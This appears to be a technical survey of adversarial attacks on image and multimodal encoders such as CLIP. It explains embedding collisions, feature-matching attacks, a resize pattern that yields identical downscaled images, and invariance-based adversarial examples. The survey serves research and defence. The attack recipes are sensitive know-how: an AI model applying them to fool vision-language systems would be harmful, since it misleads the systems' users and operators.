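# Many-to-one encoder mappings and adversarial attacks on multimodal models

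## Encoders, embeddings and inputs that share a representation

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, a sentence or a sound recording, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Image search engines and chatbots that accept pictures use encoders, and the later parts of these systems receive the embedding instead of the original input. If two inputs have the same embedding, those parts cannot treat them differently.

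Encoders map many inputs to the same or nearly the same embedding, and this is often useful. For example, a photograph of a dog and a slightly darker copy should have nearly the same embedding. But pictures that look nothing alike to a person can also have the same or nearly the same embedding, and pictures that a person cannot tell apart can have very different ones. Attackers can use both facts. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, made imperceptible changes to photographs of cats, and an unmodified public model then classified the cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra.

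### How CLIP places images and texts in one space

Many of the encoders in this literature are versions of CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, such as a picture of a puppy with the words "Pepper the aussie pup".

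Each training step takes a batch of N such pairs and computes N image embeddings and N text embeddings, all scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Comparing every image with every text gives an N × N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatched pairs in the other N² − N entries. For each image, the softmax function turns the N similarities in its row into probabilities, and the loss is small when the true text has a high probability. The same calculation on each column gives a loss for matching texts to images. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average of the two losses, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. This method, called contrastive training, produces a shared embedding space.

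Training of this kind favours details that help pick the right text out of the batch. A detail that captions seldom mention helps little with this, so training does little to make the encoder keep it.

Images and texts are "close together" only relative to other pairs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that natural images reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a fitting but vague text such as "an image of a cat", while white noise reaches about 0.25 with the same texts. Classification still works because it depends on comparisons. To sort images into categories that CLIP wasn't explicitly trained on (zero-shot classification), a user writes one text per category, and the system picks the text with the highest cosine. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) gives the usual formula for each text's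 probability, which is e raised to the power of the image–text dot product, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the texts. CLIP first multiplies the cosines by a learned factor of up to 100. At a factor of 100, cosines of 0.30 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog" become 30 and 25, and "cat" gets a probability of 99.3%. A shift of a few hundredths in cosine is therefore enough to reverse a confident answer.

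Retrieval uses the same similarity scores without the softmax. A search engine embeds the query and ranks the stored items by their cosine similarity to it. Later models added more kinds of input. ImageBind, from Meta, trains encoders for sound and other data so that their embeddings line up with those of images.

Vision-language models are language models that also receive images. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, using LLaVA-1.5 as the example. CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and computes an embedding for each patch, plus one vector that summarises the whole image. CLIP uses the summary vector to compare images with text, whereas LLaVA discards it and keeps the patch embeddings. A small connecting network converts each patch embedding into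 the format of the language model's word embeddings, and the language model then processes the sequence together with the user's question. The connector can also lose information. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared image embeddings before and after this step in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and found that image retrieval was worse after it.

Measurements on a single vector per image therefore do not directly apply to these models. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a study of how vision-language models handle unusual anatomy, averaged the patch embeddings of Qwen3-VL 8B into one vector of 4,096 numbers to compare images. Two images with nearly equal averages can have different grids of patch embeddings.

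### Exact collisions and near-collisions

The set of all inputs that an encoder maps to the same embedding is an equivalence class, also called a fibre or pre-image. Two different inputs form an exact collision if their representations are identical at some stage of the system, which need not be the encoder's output. CLIP converts text to lower case before encoding it, so "A Red Car" and "a red car" collide before they reach the network. CLIP also caps text at 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). If software truncates longer texts at the cap, two texts that differ only after that point also collide.

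A property of an input can be recovered exactly from its representation only if the property is constant on every fibre, meaning every set of inputs that share a representation (*The next Fourier transform*, 2026). If a street with a red traffic light and the same street with a green one have the same embedding, no component that works only from the embedding can report the colour correctly for both. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit for vision-language models. When two images with opposite correct answers reach the model as identical data, its average accuracy on the pair is exactly one half, and further reasoning or a second look at the same data cannot raise it.

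A near-collision is a pair of inputs whose embeddings differ so little that later components usually treat them alike. Later components could still treat them differently, since Cakiroglu and colleagues also prove that if a system has no randomness and two representations differ at all, some classifier can separate them perfectly. The researcher picks the threshold for a near-collision. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) measures the straight-line distance between two embeddings divided by the square root of their length. It also notes that checking finitely many pairs cannot establish that an encoder is one-to-one.

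Near-collisions can cause problems even without an attacker. *UISearch* (2025) measured cosine similarities between visually distinct screenshots of business software and found an average of 0.94 for one version of CLIP and 0.96 for another. A search over such embeddings may return scores of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 for three unrelated screens, so their order means very little. The embeddings may still encode the differences between screens. Embeddings that share one large component all have high cosine similarities with each other, but a classifier trained on them may still tell them apart.

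### Why collisions must exist

An image contains far more numbers than a typical single-vector embedding, so some different images must share an embedding. Suppose pixel values can be any real numbers. An encoder of the usual kind is then a continuous function, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. In *Metaphors in systolic geometry*, Guth (2010) recounts how L. E. J. Brouwer proved that no continuous map from a space of more dimensions to a space of fewer can be one-to-one. This result depends on continuity, because Georg Cantor had discovered in the 1870s that a line has as many points as a plane, so a discontinuous map from the plane to the line can be one-to-one.

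Mapping two dimensions to one shows why continuity matters. If a continuous function assigns a number to every point on a circle in the plane, at least one pair of opposite points must have the same number. To see why, subtract the number at the opposite point from the number at each point. If the north pole has a larger number than the south pole, this difference is positive at the north pole and negative at the south pole. Because it changes continuously around the circle, it must be zero somewhere in between.

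For higher dimensions, Guth gives an argument that goes back to Henri Lebesgue. A space of q dimensions can be covered with arbitrarily small patches so that no point lies in more than q + 1 of them. If the inputs form a cube of side 1 in n dimensions, with n larger than q, each patch has a set of inputs that the encoder maps into it. If every set were less than 1 across, some input would lie in at least n + 1 of them, and its output would lie in more than the maximum of q + 1 patches. So at least one set is 1 or more across, however small its patch. In the limit, as the patches shrink, this gives two inputs at least 1 apart with exactly the same output.

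The guarantee is modest for images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two images of 150,528 values are a distance of 1 apart if every value differs by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the 8-bit scale of ordinary image files. The theorem shows that collisions exist, but not that a person could see the difference between the colliding images.

Real images and embeddings are also finite in number, so they can be counted. The ImageBind encoder that Salman and colleagues studied takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,024 numbers. Each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values of 8 bits each, which makes 2^1,204,224 possible images. If the system stores each embedding number in 16 bits, there are at most 2^(1,024 × 16) = 2^16,384 embeddings. On average, therefore, at least 2^1,187,840 images map to each possible embedding, a number with more than 357,000 digits. Text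 prompts can be counted in a similar way.

The average does not show how the images are spread over the embeddings, and nearly all of the images counted are coloured noise. Photographs are a tiny and much more orderly subset. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours to estimate that describing the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, takes between 26 and 43 independent variables. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that estimates of this type later proved far too low. For handwritten digits, a newer method gave 66 variables for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, where Pope and colleagues had 7 to 13 for the whole collection. Even after a correction of that size, ImageNet photographs would have roughly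 half as many dimensions as the 1,024-dimensional embedding, so Brouwer's theorem would not force any two natural photographs to share an embedding.

The counting argument also does not apply to every system. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 values, and its encoder returns 576 patch embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers, which is more than the image had. If such a model confuses two images, the cause may be training, the connector or the resizing of the image beforehand, but a shortage of numbers in the patch grid does not explain it.

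Salvatore and colleagues measured how widely images can vary while matching the same text in CLIP. They started from images of random noise and adjusted them until their CLIP cosine with a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6, twice the usual value for a photograph that fits the text. The resulting images effectively varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, against about 20 for natural images of such scenes. Replacing the text with gibberish gave the same result. Part of that spread surely comes from the random starting points, but it still suggests that almost any noise image can be adjusted into one that CLIP ties strongly to "bedroom". These images all match the same text, though their embeddings may differ.

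### Why a useful encoder discards detail

A classifier trained on photographs of dogs has to give the same answer for a new dog in a different pose and light, so at some point the differences between those pictures must stop affecting the result. Salman and colleagues distinguish generalisation, which is invariance to nuisance changes, from invariance to changes that matter, which they call overgeneralization. Both come from the same mechanism, and no formula marks the boundary between them, because what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. For example, a car's colour is irrelevant to recognising that it is a car, but decisive when someone is looking for their own.

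Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a deep network that classifies images well without throwing away irrelevant detail layer by layer, the process many researchers had thought explained deep networks' success. Each block splits its data in two, adds a function of one half to the other half and passes both on, so that subtracting the same function undoes the step. The input can therefore be recovered exactly from any layer's output until the very end, where the network averages over positions and reduces the result to scores for 1,000 classes. One version had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as an ordinary ResNet, but needed about seven times as many parameters. Another version, with 29 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million, had an error rate of 26.7%.

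More recently, *Readout Representation* (2025) supported this by reconstructing inputs from the internal features of vision and language models, even after heavily disturbing those features. A model can therefore generalise while keeping most of the input's detail in its internal features, provided that its final answer does not depend on that detail. However, Jacobsen and colleagues found that the representations of images in their reversible network grew closer together with depth. An encoder can thus avoid exact collisions in its hidden layers and still produce near-collisions there.

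### A toy encoder

A very small example contains most of the geometry. Let an encoder take three numbers and return two:

(x1, x2, x3) → (10 x1, x2)

Suppose that x1 is the strength of a faint texture that people do not notice, x2 is the size of a traffic light in the picture and x3 is its colour. No change to x3, however large, affects the output, so each equivalence class is a straight line of inputs with the same x1 and x2 but different x3. But changing x1 by 0.1 moves the output by 1.

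The Jacobian matrix gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. The toy encoder's Jacobian has rows (10, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Any such matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions by fixed factors, called its singular values. This one stretches x1 by 10 and x2 by 1. The directions it sends to zero form its null space, which here is the x3 axis.

Oversensitivity is a large change in the embedding caused by an input change that does not matter to people. The encoder's factor of 10 on an unnoticeable texture is an example. Excessive invariance is little or no change in the embedding when the input changes in a way that does matter to people. The encoder has this fault too, because it ignores the colour of the light. An encoder can harmlessly have a null space in directions that do not matter to people and large singular values in directions that do.

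An attacker can use the two faults together. Take the inputs A = (0, 0, 0) and B = (0.1, 0, 5), whose lights have different colours. Their embeddings are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Raising x1 in A by 0.1, without changing x3, gives (0.1, 0, 0), which looks like A to a person but has exactly the embedding of B. Gradient descent finds this change. The gradient of half the squared distance between the two embeddings, taken at A, is (−10, 0, 0), so the first step changes only x1, the sensitive direction. Researchers call this procedure embedding matching.

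The Jacobian of the ImageBind encoder has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so at every image its null space has at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions. Unlike the toy example, the encoder is not linear, so its Jacobian varies from image to image, and moving in a null-space direction leaves the embedding unchanged only to first order. Moving far from the original image while keeping the embedding fixed therefore requires a new direction at each step. The singular values of a real encoder's Jacobian have to be measured.

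Some steps in deployed systems are linear, so changes in their null spaces leave the output exactly or almost exactly the same. Most systems shrink a picture before encoding it, and bicubic resizing by a factor of two is a common method. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that adding the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to four neighbouring columns of pixels before this resizing leaves the shrunken picture identical. Each output pixel is a weighted sum over eight neighbouring pixels in a row, with weights in the proportions −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3. When the pattern lines up with the first four weights, it adds −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0 to the sum. The other overlaps also cancel if the pattern starts in the correct column. Multiples of the pattern cancel too, so the change can be strong enough for a person to see.

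### Perturbation budgets and what attackers know

Experiments on oversensitivity define a small change with a perturbation budget, which is the most an attacker may alter the input. It is usually a limit on the change to any single pixel value. Salvatore and colleagues use the common budget of 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the 8-bit scale. A small limit on each value still allows a large total change, because a network can add up tiny changes across the whole picture. An altered image of 150,528 values can be a straight-line distance of about 12 from the original, where turning one value from black to white gives a distance of 1.

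Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and still labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly under all of them. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where these failed.

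Tests limited to small perturbations miss much of the problem of excessive invariance. In the toy encoder, the change from one colour of light to the other is large and visible, but the encoder wrongly keeps the same embedding. Such cases need a separate test, which changes the picture in a way that matters to people and checks whether the model's response stays the same. Researchers later formally defined these cases as invariance-based adversarial examples.

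Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, and so can compute gradients and run embedding matching directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Wu and colleagues, whose attacks try to determine whether an image was in a model's training data, base the distinction on access to embeddings. Their white-box attacker can obtain an image's embeddings, while their black-box attacker sees only the text the model writes. Many black-box attackers prepare the attack on a surrogate model, an openly available model that they hope resembles the target, and then try the resulting image on the target.

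A closed product may use a public image encoder. Anyone can then download that encoder and match embeddings on it, even though the product's language model stays secret. The resizing pattern requires even less access. Cakiroglu and colleagues can determine from the resize settings alone whether their construction will produce an exact collision, without the model's weights or any queries to it.

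## 2013 to 2020: From small perturbations to excessive invariance

Research on these failures began with image classifiers, years before CLIP. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 8-bit scale. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hard to read still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong caused an error on every digit.

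A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by its decision boundary. The natural reading of these results was that photographs lie close to the boundary, so a small step in the right direction crosses it. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "pockets" near ordinary images that random sampling rarely hits. Most of the attacks that followed aimed only at changing the label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) thought the success of such attacks might not be surprising, since the region for one label is huge and the attacker can enter it anywhere. They set the harder goal of making one picture resemble another particular picture inside the network.

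### Matching the features of another image

Sabour and colleagues start with a source image S, which the result should look like, and a guide image G, which it should resemble inside the network. Let φ(I) be the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for an image I. The attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(G)‖² over images I, with |I_p − S_p| ≤ δ for every pixel value p

The first part is the squared straight-line distance between the two lists of features. The condition is a perturbation budget, δ, which was usually 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The problem does not include a class label.

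The attacker runs the guide through the network, stores φ(G), and starts the search from the source. At each step, the attacker computes φ(I) for the current image I and uses backpropagation to find how the squared distance between φ(I) and φ(G) would change with each pixel value. This gradient equals 2Jᵀ(φ(I) − φ(G)), where J is the Jacobian of φ at I. Multiplying by Jᵀ converts the remaining error in the features into a direction in pixel space, with the largest entries for the pixels that most influence that error. An optimiser called L-BFGS-B uses the new gradient and those of recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, then picks the next image, keeping every pixel within δ of its value in the source. In one set of experiments, the search ran for at most 500 steps.

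Most of the tests used a layer of 4,096 numbers near the end of Caffenet, a public classifier similar to AlexNet. With δ = 10, the distance to the guide's features fell to about 12% of its starting value on average. For 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered picture the guide's label 95 times and never gave it the source's. For 71 of 100 pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of other images. Pictures made with the earlier label attack had features much less typical of natural images.

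Redrawing the decision boundary would therefore help little, because a new classifier trained on the same features would still receive features nearly identical to the guide's for the altered picture. For the same reason, the method, embedding matching, can also be used on encoders that have no classifier attached. The target can be any vector of the right length, so in a shared embedding space it can also come from text or sound.

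The attack depended on the particular network. On average, other classifiers mislabelled 54% of the altered pictures, but usually did not give them the guide's label. The attack also often failed on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters unless the allowed change was so large that traces of the guide became visible.

Sabour and colleagues also tested an explanation from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), whose *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to networks being too linear. If linearity were the full explanation, the attack should still work after replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source, φ(S) + J(I − S). But the images found using the approximation never got closer than 80% of the original distance, while the full attack reached 50% or less on most layers. Training on photographs did not explain the result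 either. In a copy of Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, the attack with δ = 10 again reached 12% of the original distance at the same layer, and with ordinary random weights it reached 26%. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the network's structure may be one cause, and left the question open.

### Pre-images and two kinds of adversarial example

An altered source and its guide look different to a person and have nearly the same features, so they form a near-collision. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made such pairs the main subject. They defined three sets of images that a network treats alike, each relative to a given image x:

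- The layer pre-image contains every image with the same output as x at a chosen layer.
- The logit pre-image contains every image with the same class scores as x. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities.
- The decision pre-image contains every image that receives the same final label as x.

Two images with identical outputs at one layer also have identical outputs at all later layers. The layer pre-image therefore lies inside the logit pre-image, which lies inside the decision pre-image. If the chosen layer is an encoder's output, the layer pre-image is the equivalence class of x.

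A good classifier puts all pictures of cats into one decision pre-image, so sharing a pre-image is not in itself a fault. To define when it is, Jacobsen and colleagues used an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a human judge. A perturbation-based adversarial example is an altered image for which the classifier changes its answer to a wrong one. Usually the oracle's label stays the same, which means the classifier is too sensitive. An invariance-based adversarial example shares a pre-image with the original image, but the oracle labels the two differently, which means the classifier is too invariant.

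### Recombining two images

It is hard to find out what information the class scores of an ordinary network leave out. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that can be run backwards exactly. It uses reversible blocks like those of i-RevNet but omits i-RevNet's final, lossy step. The network outputs as many numbers as the image contains, and a fixed subset of them is used directly as the class scores, 1,000 for ImageNet. The classifier ignores the rest, which the paper calls nuisance variables. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, between the 30.4% of ResNet-18 and the 24.7% of the larger ResNet-50.

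For each photograph, this network produces a set of class scores and a set of unused variables. The researchers combined photograph A's class scores with photograph B's unused variables and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly A's 1,000 class scores, and therefore the same probabilities, but it looked like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts.

Such an image must exist, because an invertible network has an input for every possible output. The experiment showed that the unused variables determine nearly all of the image's visible content. If the image had resembled A or noise, the class scores would have held most of what people use to recognise the object. The evidence consists of example images, and researchers began testing people's responses to images of this kind in 2019. A and the new image collide only in their class scores. Their complete outputs differ, so the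 network keeps the information that separates them, but its classifier doesn't use it.

The team found the same fault in a standard, non-invertible ResNet with 152 layers. They adjusted images by gradient descent for 3,000 steps until each image's 1,000 class scores approached those of a different image. This is the method of Sabour and colleagues applied to the last layer, without a limit on how much the pixels could change. It gives near-collisions, whereas the invertible network gives exact ones. The adjusted images again had class scores that did not match what they showed.

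### Why training permits it

Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If y is the label, x the image, s the class scores and n the unused variables, then

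I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The left side is all the information the image contains about its label. The first term on the right is the information in the class scores, and the second is what the unused variables add once the scores are known. Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once the scores predict the labels of the training images, the second term is close to zero on those images, and minimising the loss doesn't require the network to use further evidence. For example, a network that can recognise every cat in its training set by fur doesn't need to use shape.

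Their measurements on handwritten digits fit this account. They trained a second classifier to predict the digit from the unused variables alone. Its error rate was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error rate from the class scores. The unused variables thus contained enough information to identify the digit nearly always, without the class scores.

Under the alternative loss, the second classifier learns to predict the label from the unused variables, while the main network learns to keep its class scores accurate and to make the second classifier fail. A further term encourages the two groups of variables to be statistically independent. Training this way forces information about the digit into the class scores. Afterward, recombining two digits changed only the style of the writing, not the digit.

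The team also tested the loss on digits with a shortcut. Each training image had one added pixel whose position revealed the class, and the test images lacked this pixel. With cross-entropy, the invertible network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 57.1% of the test images. The new loss reduced this to 34.7%. When the shortcut was a background texture, the new loss reduced the test error from 73.7% to 60.0%. Both reductions are large, but the networks still relied heavily on the shortcut.

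Jacobsen and colleagues proved that the class scores keep all the available information about the label when the data change, provided that the unused variables contain none of it and the change meets certain conditions. In practice, the unused variables still contained a lot of information about the label. The second classifier's error rate in predicting the digit from them rose only to 27.7%, whereas guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. The loss also requires an invertible network, and it was tested only on digits.

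### One image and two points of reference

A single image can be both kinds of adversarial example. Suppose the pixels of a cat photograph are changed slightly until a classifier's features for it match those of a dog photograph. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". The classifier is oversensitive because its answer changed when the image did not change in a way that matters to people. It is also excessively invariant, because it gives the same answer for this image and the dog photograph even though they show different animals.

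Jacobsen and colleagues call this a change of reference. The altered image x* can be written in two ways:

x* = cat + small change = dog + large change

If the match is exact, x* belongs to the dog's equivalence class. With real networks, the match is usually a near-collision in the features, although the final label is the same. In the toy encoder, the altered input was close to A, but its embedding matched B's exactly.

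The equivalence holds only if the size of the change is unlimited. A search limited to small changes to the dog's pixels will never reach the cat. Many members of the dog's equivalence class may also be far from every photograph, in which case no small-change attack on a photograph will produce them.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses one search procedure to find both adversarial examples and invariances. For adversarial examples, it keeps the image close to a reference while changing the response of one unit in the network as much as possible. For invariances, it holds that unit's response steady while moving the image as far from the reference as possible in a chosen representation.

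An artificial task shows how testing for one fault can miss the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) considered points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on by measuring its distance from the centre, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. For a random point, this shortens the measured distance by only about 1%, so the classifier is almost always right.

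An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the ignored coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere. The classifier's answer stays the same and is now wrong, so this is an invariance-based example. The attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere and keep it there while shifting length from the measured coordinates into the ignored ones. The measured length drops and the classifier changes its answer, so this is a perturbation-based example. An attacker who stays on the inner sphere can never change the answer, because the measured length cannot exceed 1. A test for oversensitivity on the inner sphere would therefore not reveal that the classifier ignores ten relevant coordinates.

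### How robust training can add invariance

The usual defence against small perturbations is adversarial training, which perturbs the training images to fool the network and teaches it to give the original label anyway. This makes the network's answer constant within a certain distance of each image. If that distance is large enough to include images that people would label differently, the network learns the wrong answer for those images.

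The 2019 paper on the spheres gives an extreme case. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Since the pixels of a typical digit are close to 0 or 1, this step removes most changes below 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust by the usual measure. But it can also turn a picture of a one and a picture of a four into the same black-and-white image, an exact collision that occurs before the network.

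*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in trained models. It used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because this was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large perturbations. It also added a limit on perturbation size to the definition of an invariance-based example. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of an eight with a picture of another digit that the classifier already mistakes for an eight.

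Their automated attack takes a test digit and searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the candidates to improve the fit, then changes the test digit's pixels towards those of the best match, up to a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

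A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 commonly used for colour photographs. It lets an attacker fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background, which is enough to turn some digits into others.

The best-known result concerns a model whose developers had proved that it gives the original label for at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated images according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results. On the handmade images it agreed only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

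These percentages follow almost directly from the guarantee. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people on about 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones, because people changed their answer on the other 37% and 88%. The proof correctly guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but that answer is wrong wherever the digit itself has changed.

Tramèr and colleagues' comparison with an undefended network gives better evidence that robust training adds invariance. On images altered within a budget of 0.3 in ways that changed people's answers, the undefended network agreed with the new human label in 33% of cases, and a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed in none. Agreement fell as the training budget grew, and even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

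*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in another MNIST network. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on perturbation-based examples from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on handmade invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds gave accuracies of 79.0% and 71.0%, respectively. This result depended on human labels for the invariance-based training images, because the automated attack often labeled an image as a digit that people did not see in it.

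### Where the trade-off comes from

Oversensitivity and excessive invariance do not have to trade off. In a linear map, sensitivity depends on the largest singular value, while invariance depends on the smallest one and the null space, so the two properties can vary independently. A classifier that always agreed with people would have neither fault. The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues proved comes from the distance measure used in the training target.

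Suppose an image x has a neighbour of another class that is at least as close, in pixel distance, as some image of x's own class. This is common with photographs, because replacing a small object can change the pixels less than shifting the whole scene. If the budget around x includes the neighbour, a model that meets the robustness target gives the neighbour the wrong label. Any budget small enough to exclude the neighbour also excludes the image of x's own class, so the target doesn't prevent the model from mislabelling that image.

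A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the problem. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because with it and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any image perfectly by choosing the nearest example. In practice, some misalignment is therefore unavoidable, but its size depends on the distance measure, the budget and the task.

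This argument does not explain why invariance also rose in networks trained for small perturbation budgets, which rarely allow a change in the digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that tidy datasets contain features that predict the label and withstand large perturbations, but have little to do with what people recognise. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an eight. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust models agree with people more often, though those trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

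Tramèr and colleagues tested only digits, and the usual budgets for colour images are much smaller. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, with the common budget of 8/255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled these images and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Most of the model's errors at this budget are therefore still due to oversensitivity. But to score 100%, a model would have to keep the original label on several hundred images that no longer fit it.

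Robust training can have the opposite effect on a network's internal features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the feature-matching experiment on ResNet-50 networks without limiting how much the pixels could change. Once its features matched the target's, the adjusted image often still looked like the source in a standard network, but it looked like the target in an adversarially trained one. When they limited the pixel changes, they could closely match the target's features in the robust network only with a limit far larger than the one used in training.

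Tramèr and colleagues consider the two findings compatible because their result concerns final labels within a fixed distance of an image and implies nothing about the feature layers. Systems that pass on an encoder's features without a classifier depend more directly on the property that Engstrom and colleagues measured. Researchers later applied robust training to CLIP.

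## 2019 to 2023: Mapping the inputs that a network treats alike

Sabour et al. and Jacobsen et al. each built single images that a network treats the same as a chosen photograph. Each such image is one member of an equivalence class and reveals little about the rest. Nobody can list all the members, so researchers sampled them from random starting points, followed paths between them and searched large photo collections for existing ones.

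### Model metamers

Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same to a person. For example, two mixtures of wavelengths can appear as the same colour, because human colour vision depends on only three types of sensor. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to networks for images and speech. A model metamer of a photograph is a different image that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a network.

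To make one, the researchers record the activations A of a natural image or sound at that stage. They then start from white noise and adjust it by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ stands for the activations of the current input. This is embedding matching without a source image or a perturbation budget. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a cat decides in advance what the result will look like. White noise favours no object, so anything a person recognises in the result must come from the activations.

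Metamers are near-collisions because their activations never match the original's exactly. The team kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's much more closely than those of randomly chosen pairs from the training data matched each other, and only if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. As with the pre-images of Jacobsen and colleagues, a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, but earlier stages can still respond differently.

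The image experiments had 270 participants in total, who saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories for it, such as bear, bicycle or clock. In the sound experiments, 120 participants heard a two-second clip and chose which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of it.

The first tests used ten image classifiers, five of them trained on datasets larger than ImageNet, and two speech networks. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them. They recognised fewer from each later stage, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages of the image networks. People scored 89% on natural photographs in a laboratory version of the task. The networks still recognised their own metamers as accurately as the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise, and people's wrong answers to the late-stage images had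 no detectable pattern.

Recognition of metamers fell in the same way for four networks that had learned without labels, so training with category labels does not explain the drop. These networks learned to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture, and three of them were also trained to push the embeddings of different pictures apart, as CLIP is. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not help.

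### Metamers that only one network recognises

Much of the excessive invariance is specific to the individual trained network. When Feather and colleagues showed late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to other networks, those networks mostly failed to recognise them. If the task alone determined what a network ignores, other networks trained on the same task should have recognised them. Across 219 stages of different image networks, the metamers that other networks recognised poorly were also the ones that people recognised poorly.

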